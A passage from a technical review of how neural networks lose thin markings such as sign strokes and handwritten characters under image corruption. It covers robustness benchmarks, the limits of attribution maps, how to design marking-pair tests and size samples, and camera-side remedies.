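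Entry II found only 7% of the signs in clean video, so it had few detections to lose, which makes it look far more robust than Entry I. It even found slightly more signs in blurred video. The signs it found were probably the largest and clearest, which are also the hardest to hide. Removing colour stopped Entry I from detecting any signs, which suggests it had learned to depend on colour.

Noise made both entries miss many more signs but hardly changed the share of their reports that were correct. This may be because noise weakened the networks' responses to both real signs and lookalikes, so more of both fell below a fixed cut-off.

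Temel and colleagues set the five levels by eye. Level 1 has no visible effect on the signs, while level 5 makes small and distant ones nearly impossible to see. Some failures at level 5 may therefore come from missing information rather than a weak detector. But judging by eye is also unreliable, because a network may be able to use small differences between dark pixels that a person can't see on a screen. Images with the strongest darkening could look almost entirely black, yet darkening reduced recall less than any other corruption except shadow.

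More recent work has examined which parts of a picture a network relies on. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024) created 105,500 synthetic pictures of 211 German road signs, with simulated dirt, wear, lighting and camera faults. They also simulated three sets of pictures with different amounts of motion blur. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on real photographs of German signs.

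For each picture, the researchers made an attribution map with KernelSHAP, a method that hides different combinations of image regions to estimate how much each region contributes to the output. They calculated how much of the positive attribution fell on the sign rather than the background. The robustness score in the table comes from statistical tests of how often the network identified the sign correctly.

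| Motion blur | Share of attribution on the sign | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| High | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The share of attribution on the sign fell by about a fifth, while the robustness score fell by only 7%. The network may have relied more on the background as the sign became less clear. Blur also spreads some of the sign's light beyond its outline, which could lower the share even if the network still used only the sign. By calculation, a sideways blur 10 pixels long spreads about 5% of the light from a square sign 50 pixels wide beyond its outline. That is too little to explain the whole drop unless the network relied heavily on the sign's rim.

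The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how much of each picture the sign filled. If it filled half the picture, randomly scattered attribution would give a share of about 0.5, so 0.58 would be only slightly better than chance. The measure treats the whole sign as one region, so attribution could move from a thin stroke to the coloured border without changing the score. The simulator also leaves out the reflective foil's glow, which Maletzky and colleagues expected to narrow dark strokes.

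### Handwritten letters

Letters are a more direct test, because they consist entirely of strokes. In *Barnamala*, Thapa and Karki (2026) compared two networks that read handwritten Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Nepali. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels and shows one of 36 consonants or 10 digits. Barnamala, their own network, has 1.11 million adjustable weights. MallaNet, an earlier network they rebuilt from its published description, has 17.32 million.

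They corrupted the 13,800 test pictures with Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur or reduced contrast, each at five levels. The table shows the average accuracy over the five levels.

| Test pictures | Barnamala | MallaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.75% | 99.71% |
| Noise | 54.7% | 66.9% |
| Blur | 97.0% | 37.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 75.5% | 11.5% |
| Average of the three corruptions | 75.7% | 38.7% |

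The two networks are practically tied on clean pictures. Barnamala leads by 59 percentage points on blurred pictures but trails by 12 on noisy ones, so robustness to blur doesn't imply robustness to noise. Barnamala also has the higher average score, so choosing by that average would give the worse network for a noisy camera.

Both networks received the same pictures, so any picture that one read correctly still contained enough information to identify the character. Barnamala read 97.0% of the blurred pictures correctly, which means MallaNet's failures on blur were mostly avoidable. Likewise, MallaNet correctly read at least 12% of the noisy pictures that Barnamala got wrong. When both networks failed on a noisy picture, the comparison can't show whether the noise had destroyed the strokes.

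Thapa and Karki think MallaNet's design amplifies blur, but they did not test this by changing the design. They also suggest that its fixed brightness adjustment makes it sensitive to reduced contrast. This is plausible because software can largely undo a simple loss of contrast by stretching the brightness range. The road-sign classifiers in *CURE-TSR* adjusted each picture separately, and darkening hardly affected them.

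The comparison has some limits. Thapa and Karki tested their own network against a version of MallaNet they had rebuilt, although it matched MallaNet's published accuracy on clean pictures. Barnamala's score on clean pictures matches the best of its five training runs, and the results don't show how much robustness varies between runs. The test also can't show whether noise is harder than blur in general, because the levels of noise and blur aren't on a common scale.

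The researchers didn't vary stroke width or report how corruption affected individual letters. An average over many letters can hide a failure to distinguish a few of them, as happened in a separate test on clean pictures. Barnamala scored 78.9% overall on a Nepali collection with the same 46 characters, but its accuracy was nearly zero on four pairs of similar consonants. Thapa and Karki attribute these failures to differences between Indian and Nepali handwriting.

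### Objects of different sizes

Tests of object detectors often group results by object size. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever objects the user names in a text prompt. It measured how much of each version's score on clean pictures remained after the pictures were corrupted.

Each level of the pixelation test halves the picture's width again, so level 3 shrinks it to an eighth of the original. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, scores fell by a smaller proportion for objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than for objects smaller than 32 by 32. At level 3, an object 32 pixels wide shrinks to 4 pixels, while one 96 pixels wide still spans 12.

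Large objects can contain thin markings. On a road sign 96 pixels wide, the 10 mm stroke from the earlier calculations is 1.6 pixels wide. Averaging the picture down to an eighth of its width leaves the stroke with at most a fifth of its contrast. A detector could still find the sign and score well even if it couldn't detect the stroke. Stop signs, which have a distinctive outline, were among the easiest COCO objects to detect in pixelated pictures.

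Pathak and colleagues also found that object types that were larger on average kept more of their score under pixelation. The correlation was 0.52 on COCO and 0.45 on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller datasets, so size accounts for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation between types. How often a type appeared in the data made almost no difference.

A dataset with mostly large objects can make a detector look more robust than it is. At pixelation level 4, detectors kept about 60% of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. About 10% of ODinW-13's objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 42% of COCO's. The number of objects per picture may also explain part of the difference, because detectors lost more of their score when a picture contained more than three objects. About half of ODinW-13's pictures contain a single object, compared with 12%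 of COCO's.

Results on a third dataset, LVIS, suggest that object size isn't the whole explanation. LVIS uses the same photographs as COCO but labels many more objects, 58% of them small. Even so, detectors kept about the same share of their score on both datasets. Pathak and colleagues conclude that the type of picture matters more than which objects are labelled, but their comparison doesn't separate the effects of object size, the number of objects and the kind of scene.

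As with Devanagari letters, robustness here depended on the type of corruption. A large version of the detector YOLO-World kept 22% of its score under pixelation and 32% under simulated air turbulence, the shimmer seen above hot ground. A version of RegionCLIP kept 35% under pixelation and 14% under turbulence.

To find where the damage occurs inside a detector, Pathak and colleagues compared its internal responses to clean and pixelated pictures. They used UMAP, which plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The responses to the two kinds of picture differed greatly in the early layers and less in the later ones. The researchers conclude that the early layers are the most vulnerable to corruption.

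When a later layer responds similarly to clean and degraded pictures of fine markings, the network may have recovered the damaged detail, or it may discard that detail even in clean pictures. The maps cannot show which is happening. Testing the network on pairs of pictures that differ only in one stroke would help to tell.

An earlier benchmark also suggests that small objects are harder to detect in corrupted pictures. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to three datasets. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its score on PASCAL VOC, which has fairly simple pictures, 50% on COCO, and 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects.

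The PASCAL VOC figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, while COCO and Cityscapes also measure performance at stricter overlaps. The drop from 50% to 33% between COCO and Cityscapes is better evidence because they use the same measure, but it could still reflect other differences between everyday photographs and street scenes.

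Michaelis and colleagues also tested a detector on real driving pictures. After training on daytime pictures, it scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Real night pictures are a more realistic test than pictures with noise added by software, but they also have headlights, glare, deep shadows and longer exposures, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of sensor noise. Training on clear weather and testing in rain made almost no difference, but many pictures labelled as rainy showed only wet roads.

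### When the model knows where to look

Test results for Segment Anything, a model Meta released in 2023, seem to contradict the finding that small objects suffer more. The model outlines the object at a point the user marks in a picture. In *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested it with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions on 200 pictures from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. They reported that its average scores were robust to most corruptions for both large and small objects.

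The scoring method explains part of this result. It averages two scores, one for the object and one for the background, each measuring the overlap between the predicted and true areas. For small objects in clean pictures, the object scored 0.56 and the background 0.998, for an average of 0.78. If the object's score fell by 30%, the average would fall only to about 0.70, because the background's score would still be nearly perfect.

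The scores for the objects alone fell further. Most corruptions lowered the score for small objects by less than 15%, but blur lowered it by more than 30%. For large objects, most corruptions lowered the score by less than 10%, but zoom blur, which spreads the picture outwards from its centre, lowered it by more than 15%.

Small objects are also more sensitive to errors at their edges. Suppose blur makes the model draw an outline two pixels too small on every side. A square object 100 pixels wide still has an overlap score of 0.92, but one 20 pixels wide scores 0.64. The loss under blur may therefore come partly from less precise outlines rather than from failure to detect the object.

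The marked point may account for much of the remaining robustness. Huang and colleagues chose a random point inside the object's true area, which gave the model the object's location. A detector has to search the whole picture and can miss the object completely. Searching makes a faint mark much harder to detect, as calculated earlier.

Segment Anything often returns several outlines, because a point on a car door could refer to the door or the whole car. Huang and colleagues compared every outline with the correct answer and counted only the best one. This gave the model another advantage, since a system on the road would have to choose an outline without knowing the answer.

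The experiment had no version in which the model had to find the objects itself, so it doesn't measure how much the point helped. "Small" here meant the smaller half of the labelled areas in each picture, some of which may be much larger than COCO's limit of 32 by 32 pixels. The results are compatible with those of Pathak and colleagues, because outlining an object at a known location is easier than finding it. Neither study tested whether a model could make out a thin marking inside an object.

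### Why pixel error predicts failure poorly

Michaelis and colleagues used PASCAL VOC to test whether the amount a corruption changes an image's pixels predicts how much it hurts a model. For each corruption, they compared the average pixel error with the share of its clean-image score that Faster R-CNN kept.

Corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to do slightly less harm, the opposite of what was expected (a correlation of 0.45). With only 15 corruptions, this could be chance, so it doesn't show that larger changes are safer. But pixel error was a poor way to rank these corruptions by harm.

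Fog changes almost every pixel but largely preserves local patterns, so a stroke often remains darker than the paper around it. Impulse noise changes only a small share of the pixels, but it breaks up strokes and adds specks that look like small markings. Michaelis and colleagues found that impulse noise drastically harmed the detector's performance despite causing little pixel error.

The calculation in the table shows how this can happen for a dark stroke of 1 by 8 pixels with a brightness of 0.25, on paper with a brightness of 0.75. It compares brightening the whole picture by 0.2 with turning 5% of the pixels black or white at random. Pixel error here means the square root of the average squared change.

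| Change to the picture | Pixel error | Effect on the stroke | Effect on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brightened by 0.2 | 0.20 | Contrast stays at 0.5 | No new marks |
| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 0.125 | 18% chance that at least one of its pixels turns white | About 2.5 black specks per 100 pixels |

Impulse noise causes less pixel error than brightening, but it can cut a thin stroke or hide it among false marks. Brightening leaves the stroke as easy to detect as before.

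Michaelis and colleagues also tested the same detector on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the street scenes with realistic simulated fog that thickens with distance. In the densest fog, the detector kept only 51% of its clean score. Under the standard haze model, an object in fog that dense keeps 37% of its contrast at 50 m and 14% at 100 m, so a distant sign has both thinner strokes in the image and less contrast.

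Michaelis and colleagues also tried structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and patterns and is designed to match how people judge picture quality. As expected, pictures more similar to the original tended to cause less harm, but the correlation was still only 0.48.

The size of a change is more useful for comparing levels of the same corruption. In their road-sign study, Temel and colleagues subtracted each clean video from its corrupted version, represented the difference as wave patterns and averaged their strength. Within each corruption, the share of signs found generally fell as the difference grew, with an average rank correlation of 0.85. This is much less surprising, because raising the level of a corruption usually makes the change larger and the signs harder to find.

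Temel and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the wave patterns that matter most for detecting signs, much as JPEG preserves the patterns that matter most to human viewers. Similarly, d′ for a single fine marking depends only on the pixels that the marking changes.

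## Testing a model on fine markings

Overall scores and pixel error are poor measures of how well a model reads thin strokes, so a model that must read fine markings needs a separate test. The procedure below uses pairs of pictures that differ in only one marking. It requires drawings of the signs or letters, a collection of clean photographs and the ability to run the model thousands of times.

### Choosing and drawing the pairs

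The first step is to search the catalogue of classes for pairs that differ mainly in a fine marking. A tester can scale two drawings to the same size and subtract one from the other. If only a thin stroke or small patch remains, the pair belongs in the test. Speed limits of 30 and 80 differ mainly in the openings of one digit, and axle-weight limits of 2,4t and 24t differ mainly in a comma. The 24 signs in the Austrian study form 276 pairs, which a short program can rank by the area of the difference.

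Some useful pairs aren't in the catalogue. A pedestrian-crossing sign without stripes may not exist on any road, but a picture of one helps to show whether a model uses the stripes. The model must also be able to label the two pictures differently. A classifier with a single class for all axle-weight limits can't label two different limits differently, so the tester has to examine whatever component reads the number.

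Next, the tester draws both members of the pair on the same photograph, with the same position, tilt, lighting and dirt. Subtracting one finished picture from the other should leave only the marking and its blurred edge. The tester repeats this for a range of stroke widths, such as 0.25, 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 pixels, measured in the camera's original picture, while keeping the stroke length and sign size fixed. Shifting the sign by a random fraction of a pixel each time averages out the effect of the pixel grid.

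*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes a similar test, based on the optician's chart in which a letter E points left, right, up or down. Only the size of the letters is supposed to vary systematically down the chart, but the rows also get denser, with 61 letters in eleven rows, so a model might fail on the small letters because they are crowded. Putting one marking in each picture avoids the crowding. The test also includes a chart of ordinary letters, to check whether a model reports directions for letters that have none. A test that uses signs can include unrelated signs for the same reason.

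### Adding the corruption

A good test varies one corruption at a time and applies it at the point where it occurs in the real system. Distance and lens blur come first, then sensor noise, compression and resizing. Both pictures in a pair get the same random noise, and the next pair gets new noise. If the model gives different answers within a pair, the marking must be the reason. Shot noise depends on brightness, so it can't be exactly the same on the marking, but starting from the same random numbers is close enough. Some vision-language models vary their answers from run to run, so they need several runs per picture.

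ImageNet-C applies each corruption at five fixed severity levels, which may skip the level at which a marking disappears. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead drew the strength of each corruption at random from its whole range in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They found that ImageNet-C's fixed levels leave much of the range of visible damage untested.

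### Fitting the curve

Count a pair as read only if the model gets both members right. A model that always answers 8 gets half the single pictures right in a test of 3s and 8s, but none of the pairs. For each corruption, fit the share of pairs read with an S-shaped curve such as

share read = (1 − λ) / (1 + (w₅₀ / w)ᵇ)

where w is the stroke width, b sets the steepness of the curve, and λ is the share of pairs the model misses even when the marking is wide. If λ is close to zero, the model reads half the pairs at a width of w₅₀ and 99% of them at w₅₀ × 99^(1/b). With a w₅₀ of 1.5 pixels and a b of 4, the 99% width is 4.7 pixels. If λ is above 1%, the model never reaches 99%, and the report should say so.

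The 99% width depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, so the tester needs to check it directly. If the model reads 300 independent pairs at that width without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that its true accuracy there is at least 99%.

Both members of a pair have the same noise, which shifts their scores equally, so an ideal observer gets both right as long as the cut-off still lies between the two scores. This takes a detectability (d′) of 1.35 for half the pairs and 5.15 for 99%. For strokes 8 pixels long with a contrast of 0.5, in noise of 0.38, these values correspond to widths of about 0.4 and 2 pixels. A model that needs widths of 1.5 and 4.7 pixels under the same conditions is missing markings that an ideal observer could detect.

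Vision-language models can also decline to answer. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three older models on corrupted pictures and counted refusals separately from right and wrong answers. In one example, GPT-4V noticed a tag on a sheep's ear in the clean picture. At noise severity 2 it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with a stated confidence of 95%. A refusal would have been much better. But if refusals are left out of the accuracy figure, a model can score well by refusing the hard pictures, so both the accuracy and the number of refusals are needed.

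### Finding the place of loss

When a model misses a marking, d′ in the camera's picture helps show whether the camera is the reason. For the 10 mm stroke in the running example, d′ at 50 m is 19 in good light and 3.9 in poor light. The ideal observer would read almost every pair in good light and 95% in poor light, so if a model fails on most of them, the camera isn't the reason. At 100 m in poor light, d′ is 1.3 and the ideal observer would read about half the pairs.

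| Result | Likely place of loss | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| d′ is low in the camera's picture | The image | Reduce the noise or move the camera closer |
| d′ is high, and a crop from the original corrects the answer | Resizing or division into tokens | Enlarge the same region of the shrunken picture |
| d′ is high in the model's input, but erasing the marking from clean pictures changes nothing | Training | Retrain with the marking as the only cue |
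| Erasing the marking changes answers on clean pictures, but the model fails on corrupted ones with a high d′ | The network's handling of the corruption | Train on corrupted pairs and test on new ones |

A tester can check whether resizing or division into tokens hid a marking by repeating Ge and colleagues' comparison between a crop from the original picture and an enlarged region of the shrunken one. If both correct the model's answer, the marking survived resizing.

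It also helps to decide in advance what result would count as confirmation. In their eye exam, Vohra and Xu tested whether a model's readable letter height depends on the number of tokens a letter covers. They required the readable heights on different canvases, measured in tokens, to agree within 25%. Claude Sonnet's heights differed by 25 to 40%, narrowly missing the limit. Without that limit, they could easily have taken the rough agreement as a success.

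Retraining the same network at the same input size, on pairs of images that differ only in the marking, can confirm learned neglect. If the retrained network reads the marking on new photographs, its design can preserve the marking and the original training was the problem. If it fails, the early layers may be losing the marking, or the network may need more examples, since Reith and Wandell's networks kept improving beyond 100,000 examples. A quicker version retrains only the last layer. If this works, the original network's earlier layers still carry the marking.

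Few users can retrain a commercial vision-language model, but they can ask it whether the number contains a comma. If it answers correctly but still reports a limit of 24 tonnes, the model detected the comma but failed to use it.

### Erasing a marking without misleading the model

An ablation changes the picture, so the model may react to the edit rather than to the missing marking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, show how to separate these effects. They studied two networks that use ultrasound video to estimate the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that is pumped out with each beat. They filled the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the same picture, because a black patch would itself have been a signal. For comparison, they did the same to an equal area outside the ventricle.

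Replacing the ventricle changed one network's estimate six times as much as replacing the comparison area did, and the other network's only twice as much. Two independent rounds of replacements gave very similar results, with a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98 (1 is perfect). The equivalent test on a road sign is to paint over the stroke with matching sign background, then paint over an unmarked patch of the same shape.

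Erasing too little of a marking can hide a model's dependence on it. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle in only two of a video's 32 frames, the second network's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the comparison area. The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. A test of a video-based sign reader must therefore erase the marking from every frame.

When a single picture of a crossing sign can be identified by either the stripes or the walking person, erasing the stripes may not change the answer, even though the model uses both. The tester should also erase the stripes from pictures in which the person is hard to see, and record the score for each class as well as the winning label. If the scores don't change either, it is much more likely that the model ignores the stripes.

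*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) concludes that ablation was not a meaningful measure of attribution map quality in its tests on medical images. The researchers removed all the credit a map gave to pixels outside the area that experts had marked as relevant. They expected ablation to rank the edited map among the best, but it often didn't. Another explanation is that the classifier relied on pixels outside the experts' area. The objection is less serious for a known marking, because the tester isn't ranking maps and can check the edit against a control.

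### What attribution maps can show

Ablation means erasing a marking to see if it matters to the model, so the tester must already suspect that marking. A heatmap can point to something nobody thought of, such as a watermark or part of the background, which the tester can then erase. But a low-scoring region on a heatmap doesn't prove that the model makes no use of what is there.

An attribution map may be too coarse to isolate a thin stroke. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. On three of the networks, Grad-CAM, a popular method, produced maps of only 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. A stroke of 1 by 8 pixels fills less than 1% of one cell.

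Integrated Gradients can also hide a marking because it multiplies each pixel's credit by how much the pixel differs from a reference picture, which is often completely black. A perfectly black stroke doesn't differ from a black reference, so it gets no credit however much the model depends on it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result. It covers methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, whose credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the reference, and which treat features separately when the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the credit such a method gives a feature may be no better than a random guess at how the output would respond to a change in that feature. A feature with zero credit may therefore still affect the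 output.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a map of a particular trained network may still be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight datasets and recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs instead. The pair test does this for one marking.

When two classes look alike, a map of a single class can also highlight features they share. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. An ordinary map highlights the blue body, which raises the score of both species. Finer-CAM maps the difference between the two scores, which brings out the wings. The improvement is modest on the paper's main measure. Masking the top 5% of pixels lowered the right species' probability, relative to the most similar one, by 0.192 with Finer-CAM and by 0.174 with the ordinary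 map. For the Austrian sign, a similar map could show what separates the pedestrian crossing from the cyclist crossing, though it would be no sharper than the ordinary map.

A sharper map of which parts of an image a network uses isn't necessarily more accurate. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared two kinds of map for a network that recognizes hand signs. One kind closely followed the fingers, while the other covered the whole hand and some of its surroundings. When the researchers kept only the region marked by the sharper map, the network's confidence fell by 97% on average, so it must have been using more of the picture.

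A hot region in an attribution map also doesn't prove that the model uses the marking there. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that many attribution methods failed simple sanity checks. One check replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it is mostly tracing edges, so it can highlight a thin stroke that the model doesn't use. The hand-sign maps passed this check.

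A heatmap method that works on one type of network may not work on another. Nishankar and colleagues measured how often a heatmap's hottest point fell inside a box around the object. With Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, it did so in 97% of pictures on a convolutional network but only 49% on a standard vision transformer, below the 61% expected from a random point.

### Comparing the model with people

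A model can be compared with people as well as with the ideal observer. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns human performance into requirements that software can check. Under these requirements, a change to a picture that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the model's either.

Researchers showed about 2,000 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. A burst of visual noise followed each picture to limit further processing in the brain. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. For each of eight corruptions, the researchers measured visible damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and found the level at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. This was 0.91 for Gaussian noise and 0.98 for defocus blur. They require that a model's accuracy not fall when the damage is below that level.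 They also require the model's answers to stay the same up to a separate limit.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but even a model with no true loss would usually fail. The measured loss plus a margin for sampling error has to be zero or less, so such a model would pass only about one time in twenty. ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under noise, with an uncertainty of 0.61 points, which is hardly evidence of a real loss. A more practical rule would allow a small loss, such as one percentage point, and use enough pictures to rule out a larger one.

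The human limits for cars don't apply to fine markings, because a person can recognise a car through blur that erases every thin line on it. Hu and colleagues note that human data apply only to the task, kind of image and corruption that produced them. A tester therefore needs to show people the same marking pairs that the model gets, with each person seeing only one member of a pair. The tester could then require the model to do nearly as well as people at every stroke width that people read reliably.

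How long people should see each picture depends on the purpose of the test. A flash of 200 milliseconds suits a comparison with a network that processes each picture once. A comparison with drivers should allow longer, because a driver at 100 km/h takes 2.7 seconds to go from 100 m to 25 m from a sign. A test of whether a marking is visible at all should have no time limit.

Picture size matters just as much. *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions* (2026) gives the usual standard, in which 20/20 vision resolves a detail of about one arcminute, or a sixtieth of a degree. The 10 mm stroke covers one arcminute at 34 m, but it fills a whole pixel of the example camera only at 17 m or closer.

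A tester can check whether a model fails to use information in its input by showing people the same pixels, enlarged until eyesight is no longer the limit. One arcminute is 0.17 mm on a screen 60 cm away, so each pixel of the picture should be several times larger than that. To compare the camera system with a driver's eyes, the tester should instead show people a sharp picture at the angular size the sign has on the road. A 60 cm sign at 50 m would be only 7 mm wide on a screen 60 cm away, which gives too few screen pixels for a fair test. On a screen 3 m away, it would be 36 mm wide. The tester should also record the screen's brightness and calibration, and whether participants wore their glasses.

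Shen and colleagues extended the method to 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 object categories. People coped about equally well with different types of noise, while the networks' performance varied by type. One type of noise may therefore be enough for testing people, but the model needs testing on each.

### How many images to use

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new sign design lowers a confusion rate from 2% to 0.3%, close to the Austrian study's 1.87% and 0.27%. The usual formula for the number of independent images per design is

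n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The result is 614 images. The formula is only approximate when errors are this rare, so 700 is safer. The tester should then expect about 14 errors with the old design and 2 with the new one.

Testing both designs on the same photographs can reduce this number, because the tester can focus on the photographs where only one design fails. In the best case, the new design fails only on photographs where the old one also fails, and about 460 photographs are enough.

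These figures assume that each image comes from a different photograph, ideally of a different sign in a different place. Corrupted copies of one photograph share its angle, lighting and background. If one copy causes an error, the others are more likely to as well. With m copies of each photograph and a correlation of ρ between errors on copies of the same one, each photograph is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

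independent images. The table shows what it takes to match 700 independent images if ρ is 0.1. A tester can estimate the real value from a small trial with several photographs.

| Copies per photograph | Independent images each photograph is worth | Photographs needed | Total pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 133 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 77 | 7,700 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 71 | 71,000 |

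Copies of one photograph can't count as more than 1/ρ independent images, however many the tester makes. If ρ is 0.1, the limit is 10. In the Austrian study, all 1,500 test pictures of each warning sign came from one photograph and its mirror image, so at that value of ρ they would count as only about 10 independent images. Consecutive video frames are also too similar to count as independent images.

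### Mistakes that distort the result

Averaging over classes can hide a serious failure. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) added noise either to the object in a photograph or to things that often appear with it. Averaged over many classes, four standard networks lost similar amounts of accuracy in both cases. But for pictures of drakes (male ducks), noise on the surroundings lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on the bird lowered it by less than 5%. Tests on fine markings should report results for each pair of similar marks, and should count 3s misread as 8s separately from 8s misread as 3s.

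Many testers add noise or blur to the small picture that goes into the model, because it is convenient. But sensor noise enters before the picture is shrunk. In the earlier example of a thin stroke and a fourfold reduction, the ideal observer would read 66% of pairs with noise added before shrinking and 20% with noise added afterward, so the convenient test makes the model look much worse than it would be in use. Blur has a similar problem, because a one-pixel blur on the small picture is equivalent to a four-pixel blur on the original.

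A model trained on one program's noise may do well on more of that noise and still fail on images from a real camera. Training with noise may also help only with noise, so at least one type of corruption in the test should be kept out of training. The test photographs and their mirror images should be kept out too. The tester should not use the test results to choose between versions of a model, because the winner's score will then be partly luck.

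## Choosing a remedy

A remedy has to address the stage where the marking disappears. A camera with more pixels, for example, helps little if software then shrinks the whole frame.

### Longer lenses and more pixels

Doubling the focal length doubles the size of everything in the picture. If the lens opening doubles too, each pixel collects as much light as before, and d′ for a stroke thinner than a pixel rises by a factor of about 2.8, the same factor by which it falls when the distance doubles. If the opening stays the same, the light spreads over four times as many pixels, and d′ for the stroke rises by a factor of only about 1.4 when shot noise dominates. The d′ for a patch several pixels wide then stays the same, because the camera still collects the same number of photons from it.

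Doubling the pixels per side on a sensor of the same size also gives a thin stroke a gain of about 1.4, if the lens is sharp enough. With a softer lens, the extra pixels sample the same blur more finely. The extra pixels also add read noise, which cancels some of the gain in dim light.

A longer lens narrows the view. If a sign stands 4 m to the side of the example camera's axis, it leaves a 60-degree view at about 7 m and a 30-degree view at about 15 m. However, as the camera approaches, the 10 mm stroke reaches a pixel in width at 36 m in the narrow view, compared with 17 m in the wide view. At 100 km/h, the narrow camera gets 0.75 seconds of usable frames and the wide camera gets 0.35. The narrow camera may miss a sign on a bend completely, so it works best beside a wide one.

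### Exposure time

A longer exposure collects more light but also gives the stroke more time to move. Suppose a dark stroke moves sideways across the picture and the only noise is shot noise. The number of photons missing because of the stroke is proportional to the exposure time. The noise is the square root of the number of photons collected over the area the stroke darkens.

While the stroke has barely moved, the darkened area stays the same size, so the noise and d′ both grow with the square root of the exposure time. Once the stroke has moved much farther than its own width, the darkened area grows in proportion to the exposure time. The number of photons in it then grows with the square of the time, so the noise grows as fast as the signal and d′ levels off.

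If r is the distance moved divided by the stroke width, d′ as a share of its upper limit is

√(r − r²/3) for r up to 1, and √(1 − 1/(3r)) for larger r

The limit is contrast × width × √(length × light / speed), where light is in photons per pixel per second and speed is in pixels per second. The table also shows how an observer performs if it looks for a sharp stroke instead of allowing for the smear.

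| Distance moved, in stroke widths | Peak contrast kept | d′, allowing for the smear | d′, looking for a sharp stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 48% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 65% | 62% |
| 1 | 100% | 82% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 96% | 50% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 98% | 35% |

A longer exposure never hurts an ideal observer's performance, but it helps little once the stroke has moved by its own width. The performance of a network trained on sharp pictures may be closer to the last column, where d′ peaks when the stroke has moved about 1.3 widths and then falls. Neighbouring strokes also merge as the smear grows.

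Astronomers have the same problem when an asteroid moves during an exposure. They call the resulting drop in signal-to-noise ratio "trailing loss". *High-fidelity Simulations of the Near-Earth Object Search Performance* (2017) separates the loss for a filter shaped like a still point from the loss for one fitted to the trail. *Near-Earth Object Observations using Synthetic Tracking* (2024) puts the loss for the first filter at about 11% when the trail is as long as the blur spot is wide. A stroke much thinner than the lens's blur spot can therefore move by about the width of the spot before the loss becomes serious.

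The example camera's blur spot is about 1.65 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. From a car travelling at 100 km/h, a sign 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side moves through the picture at 74 pixels per second, so it crosses that width in 22 milliseconds. At 17 m ahead, the sign moves at 640 pixels per second, and a 22-millisecond exposure would smear a one-pixel stroke over about 14 pixels. Shaking adds more blur, since a camera turning at 5 degrees per second shifts the picture by 145 pixels per second at any distance.

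No single exposure suits both distances. *Non-Uniform Exposure Imaging via Neuromorphic Shutter Control* (2024) proposes setting each exposure according to the motion measured in the scene at that moment, then removing the noise that shorter exposures leave. The method requires a sensor that measures motion much faster than an ordinary camera takes pictures.

### Averaging frames

Averaging n aligned frames reduces independent noise by a factor of √n and raises d′ by the same factor, so four frames double d′ and 16 quadruple it. Averaging does not reduce blur. If defocus leaves a stroke with 24% of its contrast in every frame, the stroke also has 24% of its contrast in the average.

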